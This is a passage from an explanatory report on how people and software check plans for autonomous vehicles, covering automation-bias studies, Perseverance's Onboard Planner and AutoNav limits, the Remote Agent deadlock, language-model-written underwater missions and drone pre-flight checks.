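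Workload and habit also affect how many errors people catch. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it alternated between high and low reliability. People who only had to monitor the system caught nearly all the failures. This suggests that a rover planner who also has to finish planning a drive will miss more errors than one who is only reviewing, and that months of good AI-written routes would make a bad one harder to spot.

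Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Looking for a rock in a terrain picture is a similar task, although planners take longer over each picture and can measure what they see.

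### Reviewing the work of language models

Unlike a faulty gauge, a language model gives fluent, plausible reasons, which can make its errors harder to notice. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a language model that wrote a step-by-step plan for everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card, and then carried it out. In some conditions, people could edit the plan or supervise each step. The model worked well when the plan was good and people took part where needed, but people readily trusted poor plans that looked plausible. The task resembles reviewing a rover plan, but the participants were not specialists and had little to lose.

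*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors, all trained to use language models, worked through six written cases with advice from one. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group that got the model's ordinary advice and 73.3% in the group whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. The doctors worked alone and had 75 minutes for all six cases. A rover team should do better because it can discuss a doubtful route and simulate it, but the trial shows that neither professional knowledge nor training in AI is enough to protect against a model's errors.

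For code, the best-known recent trial measured time instead of missed errors. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the research organisation METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks in projects they knew well and allowed AI tools on a random half. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may no longer apply. The programmers' mistaken belief is still a reason to time AI-assisted rover planning, because the engineers' expectation that AI will halve route-planning time is also an impression.

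No public study appears to have measured how often rover planners miss errors in an AI-written route. The experiments make it unlikely that the rate is close to zero, but their miss rates vary too much by task, from 3% to well over half, to give a figure for rover planners.

### When explanations help

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with AI advice. People were more likely to accept the advice when it came with an explanation, whether the advice was right or wrong.

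*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with 731 people in which an AI suggested the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced mistaken trust when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. They had little effect when checking was already easy or when the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze. Unlike a maze, which has a definite answer that anyone can trace, a rover route crosses ground that nobody has driven on.

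By this standard, Crosscheck's explanations are helpful. If it reports that a drive ends at 13:30 but a photograph has to start by 13:00, the planner can check both times in seconds. A language model that labels a waypoint as bedrock could similarly mark the patch and give its coordinates, so that the reviewer knows where to look.

### How combined checks miss the same error

Teams often justify a human review by multiplying miss rates. Suppose software misses 10% of bad plans and reviewers miss 20%. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past both is

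10% × 20% = 2%

Now suppose that half of the software's misses are also invisible to the reviewers, because both rely on the same map. Out of 1,000 bad plans, the software passes 100. Fifty of these involve a hazard that is missing from the map, and all 50 get through. The reviewers could catch the other 50 but miss 20% of them, or 10. In total, 60 of the 1,000 bad plans get through, or 6%.

In general, if the software misses a share *s* of bad plans, reviewers have no way to see a share *h* of those, and they miss a share *r* of the rest, the share that gets through is

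*s* × (*h* + (1 − *h*) × *r*)

The table changes one thing at a time in the example with the shared map.

| Change | Bad plans that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Reviewers miss 10% of visible errors instead of 20% | 55 |
| A second, independent reviewer also checks every plan | 52 |
| Separate pictures reveal half of the hidden hazards | 40 |
| Separate pictures reveal all of the hidden hazards | 20 |
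| Reviewers trust the software's approval and miss 40% of visible errors | 70 |

New pictures help much more than more careful reviewers here, because 50 of the 60 plans contain errors that reviewers cannot see. Extra care would matter more if reviewers could see most of the errors the software misses, so a team needs to know why its past errors got through before it decides what to improve.

The number of bad plans that get past review also depends on how often the planner writes them. If 5% of 1,000 drafts are bad, reviewers who miss 6% of the bad ones let 3 of 50 through. If a new generator writes bad drafts 20% of the time, reviewers with the same miss rate let 12 of 200 through. A review process that was good enough for experienced human planners may therefore be too weak for a less reliable machine.

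### Ways to catch more errors

A reviewer of an AI-written route should start with data the model did not have, such as new ground-level pictures, which MobSketch can already display alongside the orbital terrain. The ripple-corridor edit fits this advice, but it is a single case, and nobody has published a comparison of reviewers with and without such data.

A planner who draws a route before seeing the machine's has something to compare it with. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before they accepted AI advice, for example by having them answer first. These designs reduced mistaken trust more than explanations alone did, although people liked them less. The task was choosing ingredients for healthier meals, so the result may not transfer fully to route planning. Drawing a complete second route would also remove most of the time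 saved by using AI. It would be quicker for one planner to mark the hazards and sketch a rough line before opening the machine's route.

A team can plant known errors in some plans and count how many the reviewers find. Airport security does this by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray pictures of bags. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. A planted error must never reach the rover. Perseverance's planning program gives each user a private workspace for copies of plans, so a team could plant errors there instead of in the plan it will send.

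Planting errors in rover plans would also provide the missing figure for how often human planners overlook them, though slowly. If a team planted one error a week and reviewers missed 10 of 50 in a year, the estimated miss rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 31%. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who easily spot a waypoint on top of a boulder may still miss one that is two metres too close to a ripple.

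Reviewers can spend more time on the riskier parts of a plan. If a reviewer has an hour to check a route with 20 segments, three of them near hazards, equal attention gives each segment 3 minutes. Spending 12 minutes on each risky segment leaves about 85 seconds for each of the others. Rover teams already do something similar when they read new sequences closely and reuse old ones that have worked on Mars. However, software may pick out the risky segments using the same incomplete map that was used to plan the route. Fully reviewing one or two randomly chosen "safe" segments would sometimes reveal gaps in the map and show how often the labels are wrong.

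### Losing the skill to review

Reviewers judge a route partly by knowing how they would have drawn it. If a model draws most routes, planners get less practice, and new planners may never get enough. The clearest recent evidence that less practice weakens skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. The doctors were watching live video, not planning routes, but both jobs require people to pick out a hazard in an image.

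Beginners may be affected more. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with AI help and some without. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. The experiment covered one short task, so it does not show what happens over a year of training with experienced colleagues.

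Rover planners train half time for about a year. To avoid this, the Perseverance mission at first accepted only people who had already qualified on an earlier rover, and they needed just a few weeks of training. Its first class of new trainees started in February 2022. All six came from the robotics team, where most had analysed what the rover's wheels and arm had done. That job is good preparation for reviewing plans because analysts see every day how a plan turned out.

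Trainees also learn by watching. *My first day roving on Mars* describes a new activity planner for Opportunity who had read the training documents and then sat beside experienced planners through whole shifts. If experienced planners mainly approve a model's drafts, trainees will see far fewer of the decisions that go into writing a plan. A mission could plan some days entirely by hand, which would also provide human routes to compare with the model's. This would take time, and Perseverance's team has already lost many of its planners.

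Spirit and Opportunity's team made a similar choice when assigning staff to shifts. Software could have done this, but the team filled in a spreadsheet by hand every two months because that showed them which positions needed more trainees.

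## How can a plan be approved if the vehicle may change it?

Perseverance revises its schedule 16 times a day on average, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026), a talk by one of the developers of the rover's Onboard Planner. Nobody on Earth can inspect those revisions before the rover acts on them. The team therefore approves limits on the rover's behaviour, such as when each activity may run, what has to happen first and how far the battery may fall. It also has to test the Onboard Planner, because the planner chooses what to do within those limits after the last review.

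### From fixed times to permitted times

Until October 2023, a master sequence controlled each of Perseverance's Martian days. It woke the rover, started every activity at a time chosen on Earth and put the rover back to sleep. An activity that overran could cancel the next one and everything that depended on it. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) reports that planners therefore allowed enough time for each activity to keep such cancellations below 1 in 100 plans. When an activity ended early, the rover stayed awake until the next start time.

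The Onboard Planner receives a plan file that lists activities with their time windows, dependencies and resource limits. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, the rover now enforces constraints that the team used to check on the ground.

| | Master sequence | Onboard Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Start times | Fixed on Earth | Chosen on the rover, within permitted windows |
| Heating and sleep | Fixed on Earth from cautious predictions | Adjusted to measured temperatures and battery charge |
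| An activity ends early | The rover waits | The next activity starts, or the rover sleeps |
| An activity runs long | The next one may be lost | Later ones move, and some may be lost |

Suppose a drive may start at 11:00 and should take 90 minutes. The rover must then take pictures for 30 minutes and finish before a radio pass at 14:00. The team would also like a 20-minute film of dust devils if there is time. The rover does one thing at a time, and it must end the drive by 13:30 wherever it is.

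| Drive ends | Pictures | Film |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 12:00–12:30 | 12:30–12:50 |
| 12:30, as predicted | 12:30–13:00 | 13:00–13:20 |
| 13:00 | 13:00–13:30 | 13:30–13:50 |
| 13:30, at the limit | 13:30–14:00 | Left out |

The team can approve this plan without looking at every possible schedule. Even the latest permitted drive leaves 30 minutes for the pictures, so only the film is at risk. In a real plan, listing every outcome soon becomes impractical. Ten activities that can each end early, on time or late produce 59,049 combinations.

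However, an early start is sometimes the worst case. Mars is colder in the morning, so motors need more heating before an early drive than a late one. A plan with enough energy for a drive at noon may not have enough for the same drive at 10:00. The team has to check both ends of a window, and sometimes times in between.

### How the Onboard Planner makes and changes a schedule

The Onboard Planner consists of two programs. A scheduler decides when activities should run, and a plan controller starts them, stops them and makes small changes. The scheduler works through the activities in order of priority:

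1. It takes the next activity and its permitted time windows.
2. It removes the times at which a dependency would fail, equipment would be busy, or power or battery limits would be broken.
3. It adds any heating the activity needs and works out when the rover must be awake.
4. If a valid time remains, it places the activity there and does not move it again in that round. Otherwise it leaves the activity out.

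Hazelrig and colleagues say an activity will start as early as its window allows about nine times out of ten, even if a later start would save energy. This can produce poor schedules. If the film had the highest priority, it would take the slot from 11:00 to 11:20, and a weather measurement that had to start at 11:10 with the same camera would be left out, even though the film could have waited.

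In return, the scheduler is fast and its running time is predictable. In an earlier talk, *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2025) gives a formula for the number of calculations. Its largest term grows with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the activities can multiply the work by eight. The developers also proved that the scheduler always finishes. To make that possible, they replaced a numerical search for heating times with a table that takes a fixed time to read. A plan can contain up to 100 activities, but the scheduler considers only some of them at once and adds more as others finish.

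*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) reports that a scheduling run took 6 seconds on average in the first year, or about a minute and a half per sol for 16 runs. But some runs take tens of seconds, and an activity due to start when a run begins would be late by the time the new schedule is ready. The scheduler therefore may not place new activities in a short period at the beginning of each schedule, called the commit window. Activities already due in that period pass to the plan controller, which decides whether they are ready to start.

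The length of the commit window is fixed. Chien's team built a model that could predict how long each scheduler run would take and adjust the window to match, but decided that the gain was not worth the extra code and testing. If the scheduler finishes sooner than expected, the plan controller can start the next activity early anyway.

The plan controller runs about once a second. If the rover is idle, the controller can start a later activity early, as long as that activity's conditions are met. If an activity isn't ready at its start time, perhaps because a motor is colder than predicted, the controller extends the heating and delays the start. If the delay gets too long, the controller rejects the activity and returns it to the scheduler.

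Larger differences lead to a new schedule. The scheduler runs again when the rover wakes up and when an activity fails, is rejected by the controller, or ends much earlier or later than expected. It also runs on a timer about once an hour while the rover is awake. In the example, a drive that ended five minutes late would only delay the pictures, but one that ended an hour late would probably lead to a new schedule that leaves out the film.

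### What the planner may not change

The Onboard Planner decides when activities run but not what they do. Each activity starts command sequences that the team wrote and checked on Earth, as they did under the old method. The planner also cannot move a radio pass. To put the rover to sleep, it sends a request to the program that handles sleep commands from Earth, and that program makes sure the rover will be awake for its next pass.

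Monitors below the planner track power, temperature, battery charge and software health. Most were already there to protect the rover from human mistakes. The developers added monitors for battery charge and errors in the plan, Gaines says. A bad schedule can therefore waste a sol without endangering the rover, as long as the monitors cover the danger the schedule creates.

Two sequences that are safe separately may still interfere when they overlap. To prevent this, each activity claims the equipment it uses, and the planner does not run two activities with conflicting claims. If someone leaves out a claim, the planner can't detect conflicts over that equipment. Waldram lists mistakes of this kind in the ground model among the causes of problem reports.

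The mission team has also left parts of the planner switched off. The software can choose between a large and a small version of an activity, or extend one until time or energy runs out. The team uses neither feature because it judged that the benefit did not justify the work of testing it and preparing people to use it. This is a sensible way to limit the problem, since nobody has to approve behaviour that the planner cannot produce.

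### What Copilot does on the ground

Copilot, the scheduler on the ground, predicts a schedule for the team to review. It also produces the plan file that the rover reads, so the rover makes its decisions using the ground model's descriptions of activities. This helps keep the prediction close to the rover's behaviour. But a wrong dependency in the ground model affects both the predicted schedule and the rover's own, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

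A predicted schedule can also be valid but fragile. If a heated activity has a narrow time window, a cold morning can delay it past the end of the window, and the rover drops the activity. When a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of slack, the team's planning program adds a helper activity 20 minutes earlier so that the rover wakes up and starts heating sooner. This uses more energy but makes a lost observation less likely.

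Setting priorities is harder, because changing one activity's rank can affect all those below it, and the rover may reschedule from many different situations. Gaines and colleagues describe a Monte Carlo method that simulates a sol many times with different activity durations and counts how often each activity runs. If ranking the film above a low-value photograph meant that it succeeded in 900 of 1,000 runs instead of 600, without affecting the drive, the team could adopt the new order.

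In April 2022 this method was still a prototype, and the mission was considering other tools. The team later settled on simulating only the most likely case each day, so there is no good evidence that it used Monte Carlo runs to set priorities in Perseverance's daily plans. Crosscheck does not replace those runs, because it does not estimate how often an activity will fail to fit into the plan on Mars.

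### Testing the planner before trusting it

The developers could not try every possible schedule, so they tested the rules that produce schedules. Parjan and Gaines report that 32 groups of tests, called verification activities, covered 154 requirements. A table linked each requirement to the tests that provided evidence for it. Engineers wrote down the expected result of each test, ran the flight software in a simulator and looked for anything they could not explain. Reviewers examined the tests beforehand and the data afterwards.

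To test dependencies, one group of engineers set up activities A, B, C and D, made A fail and removed the command sequence for C. B was allowed to start once A had finished, so it ran despite A's failure. D did not run when its condition required C to have finished, but it did run when the condition also accepted C not having been scheduled.

This difference matters when the rover is due to take pictures after a drive. If the pictures require the drive to succeed and the rover cuts it short, the team could be left without the pictures it needs for the next plan. If they only require the drive to have finished, the rover takes them wherever it stopped. A reviewer has to decide which condition the team intended, because the planner will follow either one correctly.

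In another test, an activity had a condition about something that was not in the plan. The software treats such a condition as false, even if it is phrased as "X has not been scheduled", which is logically true when X does not exist. A mistyped reference therefore tends to block an activity instead of letting it run at the wrong time, which is usually the safer mistake.

The engineers also converted real plans from sols 100 to 600 and ran them with the planner in control. These plans contained combinations of activities that the mission had needed on Mars, including some a test designer might not have thought of. For a series of long drives between sols 385 and 410, the engineers used the rover's recorded data to compare how far it would have driven under each method.

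Testing revealed 57 anomalies. Several of the critical ones involved heating, which Gaines calls by far the most complicated part of the planner. The team resolved each anomaly by changing the software or adding a workaround, such as a new flight rule. A workaround leaves the fault in place, so a person or program has to enforce the rule on every later plan. When a new release of the flight software arrived, the engineers reran a large share of the tests on it.

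Trials on the test rover followed in July and November 2022. The November trial included the first AutoNav drive under the planner's control. In a two-week rehearsal in August 2023, the team planned a sol, ran it on the test rover and used the results to plan the next one. The rehearsal met all its objectives except heating that continued from one plan into the next, which was only partly successful.

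Between May and July 2023, the team had also tried the planner on Mars three times:

- In the first trial, it controlled the rover for about 30 minutes and ran only dummy activities, which moved nothing.
- In the second, it also handled radio passes, sleep and heating, again with dummy activities.
- In the third, it ran a whole sol of real science and engineering.

More than 150 staff took part in training, which had seven sessions and over ten hours of material. For about six months after the planner went into use, the daily team included an On Board Planner (OBP) chair, a specialist in the planner's behavior who could explain schedules that surprised people.

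At first, activities could start earlier or later but had to stay in order. The second release could also reorder activities and add optional ones. The team therefore learned how the planner handled small changes before allowing larger ones.

### Results

By 25 September 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols. The team had requested 11,864 activities, and the planner had completed 10,688 scheduling runs. No anomaly had forced the mission back to the master sequence, although it returned temporarily for solar conjunction and a software update. By December 2025, the totals had passed 400 plans and 700 sols.

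Faults less serious than a forced return did occur. In the first year, five problem reports involved flaws in the planner's own software. One flaw contributed to an activity not being scheduled. Another caused the rover to reject a plan file that the team had activated in an unusual way, through a relay orbiter. Treating the 384 plans as independent trials gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.8% on the chance that a plan forces a return. That is a good record for an operational tool, but it is too short to show that the risk of losing the rover is below 1 in 500 per plan.

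The planner added nearly 800 metres of driving during the first year. Over a period of more than 300 sols, 96% of the optional activities ran, adding about 7.7% to the other activities. Such a high share also suggests that the ground model is too cautious. One dust-devil film ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing dust devils.

Some of the planner's unexpected behaviour was unhelpful. Once the rover had saved enough energy to bring the battery near its charging limit, the planner kept the computer on to avoid exceeding that limit. This drained the battery more than sending the excess power through resistors would have. The behaviour was within the rules, but it wasted some of the energy the planner was meant to save.

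Aerospace America reported on 28 October 2026 that science productivity had risen by more than 10%. That gain is plausible given the optional activities and longer drives, but a comparison of the periods before and after October 2023 also reflects changes in terrain, staffing and the rover's age. A day later, Chien and two other developers wrote more vaguely that idle time had fallen "significantly". Nearly all the public evidence comes from JPL, and most of it from people who built the planner or introduced it. They have the best data but also an interest in showing that the project worked. There appears to be no independent evaluation.

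### AutoNav between waypoints

AutoNav can similarly choose the rover's path to the next waypoint, using a 3D map it builds from pictures taken while the rover is moving. JPL reports that the rover has used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain for more than 90% of the distance it has driven, compared with about 5% for the first version on Spirit and Opportunity.

When a planner approves such a drive, they approve the waypoints and the limits, not an exact path. The limits cover different dangers, and each depends on something the rover has to measure or estimate.

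| Limit | What it does | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt | Stops the rover if it leans too far | The measured tilt exceeds the limit only once the rover is on the slope |
| Slip | Stops the rover if its wheels turn without enough progress | The rover needs camera measurements, usually about a metre apart |
| Time | Ends the drive at a set time | The rover may stop anywhere along the way |
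| Forbidden areas | Keep the path away from marked hazards | A wrong position estimate shifts the area |
| Battery charge | Ends the drive if the charge falls too low | The limit has to leave enough energy for later needs |

Some limits are proxies for a danger that the rover cannot detect well. Mark Maimone, of the rover's robotics team, told JPL that when the rover is heading towards the Sun, the team parks it by mid-afternoon because of glare in the navigation cameras. A time limit is an imprecise way to avoid glare, but it is easy to enforce.

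The spacing of waypoints also determines how much ground the team has to consider. Suppose two waypoints are 100 metres apart and the rover may drive up to 130 metres between them. If it strays a distance *y* to the side halfway along and still reaches the second waypoint, then

2 × √(50² + *y*²) ≤ 130

which gives a maximum *y* of about 41.5 metres. The rover could pass through a band up to 83 metres wide. With waypoints 10 metres apart and the same 30% allowance, *y* is at most about 4.2 metres. The ten-metre segments in the AI-planned routes may therefore have left AutoNav much less freedom than the usual spacing, if the team kept them in the final plan. The disadvantage of close spacing is that more waypoints may turn out to lie on rocks too small to see from orbit.

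Without such an allowance, the rover could stray further and not arrive. AutoNav still has to pass each path through ACE, the geometric safety check, but ACE does not assess whether the rover is heading into a sandy dead end. Forbidden areas and well-placed waypoints have to prevent that.

### When stopping is safe

Most of these limits work by stopping the rover, which is usually safe on firm ground. A parked rover does not fall, and Perseverance's radioactive power source can recharge its battery while it waits. The team loses some driving time but can send a new plan the next day, so a cautious limit can make up for an uncertain prediction.

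Stopping does not solve every problem, even for a rover. If its wheels have already sunk into sand, stopping may only keep them from digging deeper. Stopping an activity can also leave equipment in a bad position, so a cleanup sequence runs after the planner aborts an activity.

Going to sleep is another normally harmless action that can cause damage. On Perseverance, switching one heater on or off puts extra load on the small arm that handles rock samples. During some sampling work, the rover must stay awake across several activities to protect the arm and keep its force measurements accurate. The planner would normally let the rover sleep between them, so the team had to add a way to forbid this.

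Some vehicles cannot stop safely at any point in the critical phase. A spacecraft that shuts down its engine halfway through braking into orbit may fly past the planet, and an aircraft without power has to come down. A plan for such a vehicle needs a fallback that works from every point the vehicle may reach, such as a second engine or a place to land within range, and the team has to check the fallback as carefully as the plan. The fallback has to cover more starting points when the plan permits a wider range of behaviour.

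### Remote Agent and the timing fault

The fallback also depends on the software that carries out the plan. In May 1999, NASA's Remote Agent experiment took control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for two periods totalling about 48 hours. One of its programs planned engineering activities, such as taking pictures for navigation, and another, the executive, carried them out. During the first period the executive stopped issuing commands. Controllers noticed that the ion engine had not shut down when it should have.

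The executive deadlocked because of a gap between two steps in one of its tasks. The task checked whether an event had happened and, if it hadn't, went to sleep until a signal woke it. Occasionally the event happened after the check but before the task was asleep, so the signal came too early to wake it. The task then waited for a signal that would never come again, and other tasks were waiting for that task.

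*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, 2000) describes how engineers nearly prevented this failure. Two years before the failure, a team built a simplified model of part of the executive and used SPIN, a model checker, to explore the possible orders of events. They found five timing errors, which the developers said they would not have found by testing. One had the same structure as the fault that later occurred in flight, but the flight fault was in a neighbouring part of the software that the team had not modelled. After the failure, a second team quickly found the fault using model checking.

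Tests often miss such faults because they appear only when events happen in a particular order. If a fault occurs in 1 run out of 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 test runs will all succeed. A model checker can find these faults without relying on chance, but only in code that someone has modelled. The engineers could have searched the rest of the executive for the same pattern of check and wait, which would have been much less work than modelling all of it.

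The plan was sound, so checking it would not have helped. Perseverance's developers checked the planner's code with several methods, including automatic analysis of the source code, tools that detect memory errors, and the proof that the scheduler finishes. The proof rules out an endless search, but not a deadlock between the scheduler and another program. About 90 such programs share one processor on Perseverance, and a timing fault in other software has already caused the rover to reboot during a drive.

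## How does checking differ for underwater vehicles, drones, Moon rovers and driverless cars?

A Mars rover is out of contact for most of the day, but it can usually stop without harm, and nobody is near it. Other vehicles differ in how long they are out of contact, whether they can stop safely, and who else could get hurt. These differences largely explain why their operators do the most important checking at different points.

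| Vehicle | Out of contact | Can it stop safely? | Who else is at risk | Where the main checks happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | Most of a sol | Usually | Nobody | On Earth, before uplink |
| Underwater vehicle | Hours or days, except for short messages by sound | Usually, by floating up, unless ice or a ship is overhead | Ships' crews and divers | In the script before the dive, then limits on board |
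| Drone | Rarely, but the radio link can fail | Only by landing, though some can hover for a while | People below and other aircraft | On the ground, before take-off |
| Moon rover | A few seconds of delay, and about two weeks a month of silence | In sunlight, but only for a limited time in shadow | Nobody | Long before landing for the route, every few metres for the drive |
| Driverless car | Usually a fraction of a second | Often, but it may block traffic | Passengers and everyone on the road | In the car, during the drive |

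### Mission scripts for underwater vehicles

Radio and GPS signals barely penetrate seawater. Operators can exchange short messages with a submerged vehicle by sound, but they normally send its mission while it is at the surface. The vehicle may then be away for weeks. The UK National Oceanography Centre's Autosub Long Range 1500 once spent five weeks at sea without a support ship, covering about 2,000 kilometres and using half of its energy.

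The mission is a script of movements and limits. A file from the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute in California, MBARI (2019), sends a water-sampling vehicle on a route of almost 97 kilometres. A program generated the file, and its header warns the operator to check it carefully. These are its main limits:

| Quantity | Limit in the file |
|---|---|
| Total time | 32 hours 19 minutes, which is 120% of the estimate |
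| Depth | 200 metres on the main legs, 210 for the whole mission, abort at 220 |
| Height above the seabed | At least 50 metres on the main legs and 30 for the whole mission |
| Position | Abort if the vehicle surfaces and cannot get a GPS fix in the time allowed |

The mission ends with a trip to a recovery point near the shore. An operator should check that the battery can last the full 32 hours, because the vehicle may run that long before the timer stops it.

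The time limits for single legs are tighter than they look. One leg is 1,556 metres long and has a limit of 1,556 seconds. At the set speed of 1.5 metres a second, the vehicle would cover the straight-line distance in 1,037 seconds. An opposing current of 0.5 metres a second would slow it to 1 metre a second and use up the entire limit. Because the vehicle also dives and climbs, even a weaker current would use up the limit.

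A comment in the file gives the depth limit as 5 metres below the commanded depth and the abort limit as 10 metres below it, but the actual values are 10 and 20 metres. This may be harmless, since someone may have widened the limits on purpose without updating the comment. Software ignores comments, so only a person reading the file would notice the mismatch.

MBARI's long-range vehicles use a different kind of script. *TethySL* (Meckler, 2016) describes how software compared each script with a schema, which required parts such as a mission timeout, before the script was compiled into code for the vehicle. Meckler's prototype added checks while the operator was typing. It looked up each behaviour and setting in a library of valid names and confirmed that the units matched, so a depth in seconds produced an error. It also checked any other script that the mission included. These checks would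 not catch a depth of 200 metres where the scientist wanted 20.

A later MBARI script sets its own mission timeout, loads a shared file of standard safety limits, and sets values for those limits, such as the minimum height above the seabed. This makes operators less likely to leave out a limit, but a mistake in the shared file would affect every mission that uses it.

Operators can also simulate the dive. *Developing a Simulator for Collaborating LRAUVs* (Park, 2019) calls simulation before deployment critical to the success of MBARI's long-range vehicles. The existing simulator was hard to use but accurately showed how a vehicle would carry out its programmed mission. A simulated dive can reveal a leg that runs in the wrong direction or a timer that is too short, but it can predict the effect of a current only with a good forecast of that current.

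Nobody can correct an underwater vehicle during most of its dive, so some designs add a last check on board. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a National Oceanography Centre vehicle that inspects structures and takes core samples. A program between the operator's instructions and the autopilot, called the Last Response Engine, enforces the safety rules. Researchers had previously modelled this design and verified the model with a proof program.

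### Underwater missions written by language models

In *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026) had three language models plan inspections of an offshore structure by an underwater vehicle. The models worked from an ontology, which is a structured database that lists the vehicle's equipment, the available actions and the requirements of each type of mission. Each model had five attempts at each mission. The researchers judged whether each step's preconditions were met and whether the plan would complete the mission.

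| Model | Inspection plans that would succeed | Inspection and anode-test plans that would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-OSS | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Anodes are metal blocks that protect a structure from corrosion, and testing them requires a robotic arm. Even the best model failed most attempts at this longer mission. It succeeded in all five attempts at the simple inspection, but with so few attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% (the 95% upper limit). These are small models that ran on a single workstation, so stronger ones might do much better.

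The models also had to decide whether a vehicle had the right equipment. With the requirements from the ontology, GPT-OSS was correct in all 15 runs. Without them, it was correct in 2 of 5 runs when the vehicle had no arm, because it tended to conclude that the vehicle could do the entire mission. Ordinary software could do this check, because the database already contains both the requirements and the vehicle's capabilities.

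An operator can edit the plan before the mission and approve each action during it. In one simulated inspection with a four-step plan, GPT-OSS needed no corrections, while Qwen2.5 needed 3.4 on average. Approving each action works for a vehicle on a cable but would rarely be possible for one that is submerged and out of contact. Its plan would have to be right before the dive, or onboard software would have to catch the errors.

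Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, tested a check of this kind. When the vehicle strays from its route, a language model proposes a new one. A program called the solver then tests the route against three limits:

- It must stay a safe distance from the edge of the permitted area.
- Its speed must be within the permitted range.
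- Its turns must be wide enough for the damaged vehicle.

In a lake trial, the researchers removed the vehicle's lower rudder and started with a planned turning radius of 4 metres, although the damaged vehicle needed about 10. After the vehicle left the route, the model proposed a radius of 12 metres and half the speed. The solver accepted these values on the first attempt, and the vehicle finished the mission.

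The trial shows that the parts can work together, but it is limited evidence that the check is effective, because the solver had nothing to reject. The lake was at most 2 metres deep, and the model ran on a computer on shore with a mobile data connection, so the vehicle was never out of contact. In a run without a fault, the vehicle strayed up to 2.8 metres from its route, just below the 3-metre threshold for declaring a fault, so a slightly stronger disturbance could have caused a false alarm.

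Chen and colleagues also asked four models to draw a turn too wide for the permitted area. All four drew a path. Kimi K2.5 reduced the radius to one that fitted, while Qwen3-max drew an almost straight line. With the shortest instructions, Kimi K2.5 drew a smooth arc that looked reasonable but never returned to the start. The three limits might not catch that error, because an incomplete route can be slow, gentle and well inside the boundary.

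In a simulation with a current, the model also proposed a rudder correction of about −11.5 degrees. The software accepted it after checking that the angle was within a safe range. If that range is the same in both directions, a correction of +11.5 degrees would also have passed, and it would have pushed the vehicle farther off course.

In *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026) of NATO's maritime research centre argue for giving language models a smaller role. They write that much of the effort in sea trials goes into finding out what went wrong. A language model could organise alarms and logs, suggest likely causes and compare a few possible changes to the mission. Any action would still have to pass the vehicle's existing safety checks, and the operator and validated planning tools would make the final decision. The paper offers no test data,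 but its advice fits the results above, where the models did worst on long plans.

Some navies are moving faster. Quwa reports that in a 2026 South Korean exercise, a language model wrote the plan for a mine search involving two uncrewed boats and an underwater vehicle.

### What an autopilot checks before a drone takes off

A drone usually stays in radio contact, but its operator may have only seconds to react to a mistake. A multicopter can hover until its battery runs low, while most fixed-wing drones have to keep moving. Both eventually have to land, and there may be people below.

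PX4 is a widely used open-source autopilot. According to its documentation, it checks a mission when the operator uploads it and again just before the mission starts. It refuses to start if, for example:

- a waypoint breaks a geofence, which is a boundary on position or altitude;
- the operator has made a take-off or landing step compulsory, and the mission has none;
- the landing approach of a fixed-wing drone is too steep;
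- the mission defines more than one landing sequence.

It also warns the operator if the first waypoint is very far from the take-off point, but the mission can still start. This can catch a mistyped coordinate or a mission left over from another site.

These checks take very little computing power because they examine only the mission file and a few settings. They do not compare the route with a map of buildings or hills, so a waypoint 50 metres above the take-off point passes even if a 60-metre hill is in the way. The ground-control program QGroundControl can display terrain height along the route, but a person has to check it.

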